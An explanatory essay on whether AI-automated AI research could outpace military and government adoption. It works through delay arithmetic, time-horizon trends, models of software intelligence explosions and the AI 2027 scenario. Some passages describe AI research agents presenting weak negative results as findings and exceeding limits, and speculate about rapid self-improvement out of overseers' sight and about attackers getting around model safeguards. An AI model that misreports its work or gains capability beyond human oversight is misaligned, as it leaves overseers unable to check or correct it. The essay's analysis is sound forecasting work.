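# Would AI-automated AI research outrun adoption by militaries and governments?

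## What does it mean for AI progress to outrun a government?

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and release stronger ones several times a year. Governments are slower to buy, test and authorise these models, and their staff then have to learn what to do with them. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have AI systems do the work of their own researchers and engineers. If that works, models may improve faster than they do now, and a model that an army or intelligence service has just learned to use may be far behind the best one that exists.

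AI R&D automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, while the stock of chips stays the same.

The claim that AI progress would outrun a government compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of institutional change. An agency that needs two years to absorb a new tool may do well if the tool changes little in that time, but it is in trouble if the tool improves a hundredfold. The dispute is therefore about the ratio between the two speeds. The full claim is that automated research would make capability grow faster, that government delays would not shrink in proportion, and that the gap would be large enough to change what a government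 can do. Someone can accept that research will speed up and still think that governments will speed up with it, or that being behind will not matter much.

### One model and one intelligence unit

Suppose a company releases a new model today and an intelligence unit wants to use it. The unit's analysts read intercepted foreign-language messages and write assessments for commanders. The unit and the durations below are hypothetical.

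The model's capability is what it can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The company's testers have already found that it can read several thousand documents and draft an assessment that would take a good analyst two days. Deployment means making the model available to users, which the company does this morning for anyone with a credit card. An analyst can try it on her phone at lunch, but not on intercepts, because those sit on a classified network with no internet connection.

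The access delay is the time from the model's release to its availability on the government's own networks. Before the model can be made available, officials need a contract, a secure place to run it and a security approval. They get these through the acquisition system, the rules and offices a government uses to set requirements for equipment and software, budget for them, buy them and test them. Suppose the access delay is nine months.

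The integration delay is the time from when a model becomes available to when it is in routine use in missions, with training, testing and procedures changed to suit. The analysts can now log in, but someone still has to try the model on old cases whose outcome the unit already knows. Lawyers have to settle which intercepts may go into it, and the unit has to decide who is responsible for an assessment the model drafted. Suppose this takes another nine months. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) places much of the difficulty at this stage. It cites research by Tangi and colleagues, who argue that governments gain from AI only when their structure, governance and culture change, and it treats the belief that results depend mainly on the model's quality as a critical mistake.

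Adoption is a decision by a person, unit or agency to use a technology in its work, and it can come early or late in this sequence. One analyst may adopt the model in the first week for background reading from public sources. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) uses the word both for individual employees using an assistant and for an agency changing how it makes decisions, so a figure for "adoption" could refer to either, or to almost anything in between, unless the term is defined. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and organisations, rules and habits change to fit it. Other units copy the first to use the model, job descriptions change, and in time the armed forces may rewrite their doctrine, the agreed principles for how they fight and use their equipment. How far a military gets depends on its adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility it needs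 to take up an innovation.

### The arithmetic of delay

By the time the unit uses the model routinely, the model is 18 months old. How far behind this leaves the unit depends on how fast capability grows. The most widely used measure for this purpose is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* proposed the version with a 50% success rate and reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026), the research organisation that maintains the measure, later found a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023.

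If capability doubles every D months and the agency's model is L months old, capability has doubled L/D times since that model, so the frontier is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). In the table below, a doubling time of seven months represents the long-run trend, and four months represents the more recent one. Two months is a hypothetical figure for what automated research might bring.

| Age of the agency's model (L) | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 2 months |
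|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |

Doubling the delay or halving the doubling time squares the factor. The unit with the 18-month-old model is behind by a factor of about 6 at D = 7, about 23 at D = 4, and 512 at D = 2.

Suppose the government now reforms its approvals and cuts the access delay from nine months to one, so that L falls from 18 months to 10. If D is still four months, the factor drops from 23 to under 6. But if D has meanwhile fallen to two months, the factor rises to 32, and the unit is further behind than when it started, even though it has removed almost half of its delay. The factor stays constant only if L/D does, so to stay at 23 the unit would have needed to halve L to nine months.

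L keeps rising after a model enters service. If a unit waits another year for the successor, L rises from 18 months to 30, and at D = 4 the factor rises from 23 to 181. How often an agency replaces its models can therefore matter as much as how quickly it gets the first one. D may also change during the delay, in which case the exponent is the number of doublings that took place. Six months at D = 4 followed by six months at D = 2 give 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 doublings, so a year-old model is behind by a factor of 23.

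Vaintrob points out that a fixed delay turns into a growing gap if progress is faster than linear. Under steady doubling, the difference in capability grows but the ratio stays constant. Suppose an agency lags the frontier by 12 months (L = 12) and the length of tasks models can manage doubles every four months (D = 4). When the frontier model manages 16-hour tasks, the agency's model manages two-hour tasks. A year later, they manage 128-hour and 16-hour tasks. The frontier model's tasks are eight times as long on both dates, but the difference has grown from 14 hours to 112.

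### Two views of the ratio

The best-known picture of a collapsing D is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published for the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. They predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the coming decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and they present the details as informed guesswork.

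*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the essay that readers usually set against it, appeared twelve days later. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades, because methods, applications and adoption each move on their own timescale. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* clarifies that they expect slow and gradual impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, correcting the many readers who thought they were predicting that AI would stall. They see a long L beside a short D as roughly how powerful technologies have always arrived.

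The claim that AI will outrun governments thus combines the fast research of *AI 2027* with the slow institutions described by Narayanan and Kapoor. In the guide, they warn that the two worldviews rest on different causal accounts, and that someone who picks parts from each risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Their worry is fair. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, records the argument that highly capable systems might solve their own deployment problems, in which case L would fall along with D.

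The combination is still consistent while AI systems are good enough to accelerate AI research but not yet good enough to reform a procurement office. *AI 2027* contains such a period, in which the US Department of Defense signs up the company "but integration is slow". It is less clear how much can happen in that period. In November 2025 both sets of authors signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which says that AI will spread gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. It also says that before then, automating parts of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically. A very short D together with a long L therefore requires either research automation that arrives well before the other abilities of strong AGI, or obstacles in government, such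 as statutes and secrecy rules, that more capable software does not remove.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A 64-fold improvement on a test does not imply a 64-fold increase in military value. The time horizon is based on software tasks and usually on a 50% success rate, and few commanders would accept an assessment on those terms. The paper that introduced the measure acknowledges that the real-world meaning of benchmark results remains unclear. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass but which differs from lawyers' daily work. He proposes a different measure for each stage of a technology's spread: benchmarks for capabilities, studies of how much a tool helps its users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation of whole organisations. For the intelligence unit, the measure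 for that last stage might be the share of its warnings that were correct and came in time. We can't calculate how fast that share would rise from a time horizon that doubles every four months. Both camps accept that test scores differ from usefulness, but Asterisk reports that they disagree about how much.

An older model may also be good enough. If the analysts mostly need translations, and last year's model translates well, the unit loses little by keeping it. Even people who have access to newer models may not use them. The guide to AI as normal technology reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Some of the others surely didn't need anything better. But use of the thinking models rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically,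 so part of the obstacle had been having to select one from a menu. A change in the product can sometimes remove a delay that looks like settled habit.

A lag of the same proportion can matter less for a given job once both models pass the threshold for doing it. Suppose the unit wants to delegate a job that takes an analyst ten hours, and assume, generously, that the time horizon is a guide to what it can delegate. In the example above, with the frontier at 16 hours and the unit's model at two, only a competitor with the newest model can delegate the job. A year later, at 128 hours and 16, both can. The frontier horizon is still eight times as long, but the competitor has lost its advantage in that job. Narayanan and Kapoor add that crossing a threshold is necessary for real-world impact but not always sufficient, since legal and organisational barriers may remain.

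L can also vary within a government. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while many other sectors face substantial obstacles. An agency's programmers may be using a recent model while its analysts wait for approval. The position of the frontier is also uncertain on any given day. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that tracks the measurements, a result may come some time after a model's release, and METR may skip some models altogether.

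### Behind whom?

So far, the unit has been compared only with the frontier. But its government has to deal with specific actors, each of which lags the frontier by a different amount of time.

A state's advantage over a rival depends on the difference between their delays. If both states field models that are 18 months old, neither gains an advantage, however far ahead the frontier is. Suppose instead that the rival's companies trail the frontier by six months, the lag that *AI 2027* gives China's leading company in mid-2026, and that its intelligence service needs only six more months to bring a model into routine use. The service then works at the level of the frontier 12 months ago. The unit, at 18 months, is behind the service by a factor of 2^(6/4), or nearly three, even though the unit's own country has the better companies.

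An AI company has no access delay for its own models, and it can use them before it releases them. If it uses them for three months before release, the unit is 21 months behind the company's staff, a factor of about 38 at D = 4. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of AI and American agencies, argues that the gap between governmental and private capabilities widens as agencies fall further behind the technological frontier. The main danger here is losing the ability to supervise the company, rather than losing a war, because officials may be unable to check what the company tells them about its systems. A government can buy the company's products earlier or require disclosure by law, which it cannot do with a rival. But officials must first know that there is something to ask for, and in the joint statement both camps call rapid capability gains in secret dangerous and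 potentially catastrophic.

An attacker, such as a criminal group that breaks into government networks, has no acquisition system and no doctrine to rewrite. It can start using a new model on the day of release if it gets around the company's safeguards, or it can wait for a comparable model that anyone may download. The typical attacker's delay hardly matters, since one intruder is enough. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed of adoption. This is easier to believe of attackers than of hospitals or courts. Defenders can rely on an older model if it finds the same flaws as the attacker's newer one, but one missed flaw can be enough to let the attacker in. Even after a flaw is found, every office that runs the faulty software still has to install the repair, and each has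 its own delay.

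## How fast would AI research go if AI did most of it?

All these gaps depend on D, the time capability takes to double, and D depends on how quickly a few companies can do research. Automation shortens D only if AI can take over the steps that now take most of the time. D also depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find.

### The steps of AI research

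A team at an AI company has an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and judges the result. If the idea works, the team uses it to train the next model, which helps with the next round of ideas. *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic in June 2026, is the fullest public account of how much of this work a company has handed to AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the model, Claude, but the footnotes qualify most of the impressive figures.

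Coding has changed the most. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review has become a bottleneck because people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every change first. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

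AI also runs experiments well when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and METR got a very different result with code that had already been heavily optimized. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, six models started from record 78, with up to $10,000 to spend, and contributed little. METR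 estimated that a further 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 when humans do the work, but calls this figure very uncertain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) builds a model around the common remark that AI contributes to frontier research but picks only the low-hanging fruit.

People still choose most of the ideas. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement at 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. It preferred the model's proposal 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 other points, where the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Claude may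 therefore be quite useful when a researcher has gone off track, but still unable to replace a researcher who is making good choices.

A frontier training run can occupy large data centres for months. AI can help keep it going. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two to three days. OpenAI advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI left this out of its 81-page technical report on GPT-5.6 Sol, known as a system card.

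Suppose AI did 90% of the work in no time and people did the other 10% at their old pace. Research would go ten times as fast, and further improvements in AI would add nothing until AI took over some of the last 10%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic sees the same effect in its own code review. Machines can also be the slow part, since a training run takes as long as before even if an agent wrote its code in an afternoon.

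### The feedback model

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all these steps while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They expect an initial jump in speed, because the chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably millions within a few years. They estimate that AI software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that with so many copies doing research it might double every month or two.

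Dean Ball similarly predicts in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Such headcounts can mislead if each AI works much more slowly than a person. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first systems able to do the whole job may have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to remove this handicap fairly soon.

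Whether research then keeps accelerating depends on r, the returns to software research. Let E be all the research effort so far and S the level of the software. S doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers improve by an equally useful amount. Software rises with effort as S = E^r, so each time E doubles, S doubles r times. Because AI does the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S: dE/dt = cS, where the constant c depends on the number of chips.

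Substituting for S gives dE/dt = cE^r. E therefore grows at a proportional rate of cE^(r−1), and S at r times that rate. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so both rates rise as effort accumulates and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so both rates fall and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, both rates stay constant and growth is exponential.

The same equations give the length of each doubling. S doubles when E rises by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Twice as many researchers work on it, so it lasts 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort and 0.89 times as long as the last, while at r = 0.8 it takes 2.38 times as much effort and 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

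| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 16 months | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2 months | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 month | 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | infinite after 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | infinite after 3.4 months |

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This is physically impossible, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. They see no good reason to think that limit is only slightly above the first systems that can automate research. Their model leaves out the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and including it would bring every path closer to steady exponential growth.

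Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly similar to the current yearly gain from software and chips combined. Governments hoping for slower progress would have to wait until the second year.

These figures are doubling times for software, so they have to be converted before they can be compared with D, the doubling time of the time horizon. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough conversion. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given level of capability requires, roughly triples each year, and the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold. Together they multiply effective computing power by about 13.5 a year, which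 is 3.8 doublings. This conversion assumes that the time horizon now doubles every four months and that its growth rate changes in proportion to that of effective computing power. If automated research doubled algorithmic efficiency every two months with chips fixed, effective computing power would double six times a year, and D would fall to 2.5 months. If training computing power also kept growing at its present rate, the initial jump alone, with no explosion, would bring D to just under two months, about the hypothetical figure used earlier for automated research.

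### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r today by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the human effort behind it grows. Epoch AI, a research institute, did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people who published in the field. Eth and Davidson report that its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. In the model, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the one before if r were 0.8, and about a third less time if r were 2.4.

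Epoch's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson give these less weight than the estimate for image recognition, partly because most of them don't involve deep learning, the method behind current models. They also derive a value of about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of 7% a year in computer programming jobs and degrees. They advise readers to be especially cautious about this figure.

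Their best guess of r for language models is 1 to 4. This is higher than the figure for image recognition because that figure leaves out improvements made after training and gains in capability rather than efficiency. Each might double r, though only informal estimates support this. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the initial jump and the distance to the limits of software in more detail. It relies heavily on the same estimates of r, so it isn't an independent check on them.

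### The shortage of chips

All these estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly, and that growth may have produced much of the progress they attribute to researchers. Testing an idea about AI training usually requires an experiment, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only about 10% to final training runs. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and running the researchers themselves would take up some of the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

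Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could catch design errors before an experiment starts and end the experiment as soon as the result is clear. It could also concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts and the software around a finished model.

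Eth and Davidson also admit two weaknesses in this reply. First, if an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the best current model, ever larger experiments will use up the savings from efficiency. Second, each past increase in computing power may have made a new set of easy discoveries possible, and this would stop if the chips stayed the same. They therefore lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, provided that AI has fully automated the research, chips are fixed and people don't intervene to prevent it.

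Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour and computing power are substitutes, in which case plentiful AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, or complements, in which case extra researchers soon add little without more chips. The two were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a version that allowed for the growing size of the best models. Their result therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, a question Eth and Davidson couldn't settle either.

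Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some discoveries may therefore help only when training uses a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training uses more computing power.

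Companies could learn more about how research progress depends on labour and computing power by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Until a company publishes such results, any estimate of r that assumes fixed chips will be mostly judgement.

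In reality the number of chips wouldn't stay fixed. World AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, and success in AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more. Local opposition slows this growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Training time is a separate obstacle, since progress would have to wait if each new generation of AI researchers needed months of training. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total stays under 20 months however many runs there are. At 75%, it stays under eight. Davidson estimates that retraining would multiply the time between fully automated research and strongly superhuman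 AI by a factor of one to three. If it tripled that time, an agency that needs 18 months to bring a model into routine use might field one generation in time instead of none.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

If AI research accelerates, METR's time horizons should double faster. Anthropic also puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, and cites three of its own models as examples. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. These three models alone imply a doubling time of just over three months, so the estimate depends on which models are included. If the four-month doubling time holds, models in 2027 will complete tasks that take a person weeks.

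METR has since found that the tasks Claude Mythos Preview can complete half the time take skilled people at least 16 hours. That is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, its success rate never drops to 50%, so METR gets only a lower bound. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR also needs to know how long they take skilled people.

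Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a blog on AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on AI. It stays near zero through February 2026, reaches about $150 in June and climbs to roughly $600 by late August. METR assumes that human work on the NanoGPT contest costs $150 an hour, so $600 would buy four hours of it. The chart doesn't show how much research OpenAI gets for this spending, but any effect on the speed of research would come largely after the point at which METR can no longer measure it well.

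A shorter doubling time wouldn't prove that AI had caused it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Above 1, an improvement in one development cycle leads to a larger one in the next, and below 1 its effect dies away. The paper shows that progress from other sources can be rapid while the number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. A government that tracks only how fast capabilities improve could therefore raise a false alarm, or fail to notice when the number passes 1.

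### Can agents do research without a score to improve?

Most benchmarks of AI research measure how well agents can improve a score on a preset metric, and agents have become good at this. The company Prime Intellect reported that a large automated search had beaten its human baseline even on the NanoGPT contest, where METR's six models contributed little. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what agents do without a preset metric. They argue that ordinary peer review is a poor test because it is erratic and because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

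Instead they obtained two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for chips and full access to the web. The papers' findings weren't online, so the agent couldn't look them up. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

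The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from ideas close to the human authors' ideas, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers did not accept either paper in dozens of rounds of review, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They also exceeded strict length limits and left more than half of the model credit unspent.

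Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and the result agrees with what they already believed. But Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, which failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to test newer models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and a result from the summer of 2026 may not hold for it.

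Anthropic got a very different result when it gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

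The agents designed their own experiments in both studies. Anthropic's agents had a score to raise, while the agents in the rejected papers had to judge for themselves when a question had been answered. Anthropic argues that this kind of judgement may matter less than people think, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale things up and fix what breaks. That describes much AI research fairly well, but even routine work requires noticing when an approach has failed, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly.

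### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

On a broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since Claude writes code for the next Claude. In METR's research note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain that other people reserve the term for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. They therefore ask more narrowly whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or chips.

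Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much better algorithms improve capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A model gains about 6.5 points when effective computing power rises 2.7-fold. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort. With the first two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

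Cunningham and colleagues estimate the output gain per index point using a survey of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The estimate treats this as the gain since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. Claude gained 16 points on the index over roughly the same period. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point added about 9% to output, well below 15%.

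The calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and the return to research could be higher than 1. They also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. Using tenfold instead of threefold raises the return to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it.

But the 9% is probably much too high. Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated their gains, and technical workers surveyed by METR put theirs at 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If, as they assume, an input's share of spending reflects its importance, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is only 3% per point, below the threshold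 on either estimate of algorithmic progress. The feedback was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself in the first half of 2026, even though AI was already making research faster.

It may not stay too weak. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, because a model that can work alone for hours adds more to research than one that completes lines of code. In its note, METR lists several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

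Forecasts differ widely too. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. (Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.) Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI able to build its successor could still have to wait for the chips.

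Progress might also accelerate only in certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, with the fastest gains in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. A system that keeps getting better at making training code run faster may not improve as quickly at anything else. The intelligence unit's warnings are among the hardest outputs to check, because it may take months to learn whether one was correct, and some never get a clear answer. D could fall to two months for writing software and stay much longer for judging what a foreign army is about to do. Breaking into computer networks is more like writing software, because the attacker finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

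## What do the fast-automation scenarios assume about governments?

Anyone who forecasts automated AI research also has to make an assumption about what the government does in the meantime. In *AI 2027*, the US Department of Defense struggles to absorb OpenBrain's models in late 2026. In one of the story's two endings, its commanders rush a far more powerful system into service in 2028 and accept taking humans out of the loop. These are very different assumptions about L, and several of the story's conclusions depend on which one holds.

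### The schedule in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues express research speed as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier already allows for time spent waiting for experiments. It covers only algorithmic progress, which they take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its normal speed.

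| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier | The US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant | about 2 | The Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the top research engineers | 3 | OpenBrain briefs a small group of officials |
| March–May 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | The President sees an early version |
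| June–July 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | The President declines to slow OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | 25 | The White House draws up plans for a conflict with China |
| September–October 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain |
| December 2027 (one ending) | Superintelligence | – | Cabinet members and military leaders consult it |

A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all the intellectual work of AI research. A superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

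The multipliers are far smaller than the AI workforces that produce them. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human speed, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits the multiplier to about 50. The forecast therefore already accounts for scarce chips, so critics who cite the shortage are arguing that it would be worse than the forecast assumes.

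In June, the multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times as fast. If the time horizon would otherwise double every four months, the doubling time D falls to about 24 days. Going from the superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, which is also how long the hypothetical intelligence unit waits for access to a model. Even if OpenBrain had released its March model immediately, the unit's analysts would not have had access to it until December, when superintelligence already existed.

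Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but he sees value in specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. Their account of the government is also a specific hypothesis of this kind.

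### What officials know, and when

In AI 2027, the US government starts out as a customer. The Department of Defense hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but integration is slow, which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to bureaucracy and procurement. In a note, they specify an Other Transaction agreement, which avoids most of the usual procurement rules, with a DX rating, the department's highest priority. They aren't at all confident about this detail. If they're right, the department has already taken a fast route to a contract, so most of the remaining delay must come after it is signed.

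From January 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. Agencies can't start the process of getting access to them, so the delay that matters is how long officials take to find out that a model exists. OpenBrain tells the executive branch about Agent-2 within about a month, because the executive is basically the only body able to stop the company and might find out anyway. About 50 officials know the model's full capabilities: 15 in the White House, ten each in the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five in the AI Safety Institute. Chinese spies also know, and they steal the model in February, so for a time a foreign government has a copy of Agent-2 while most American officials don't know what it can do.

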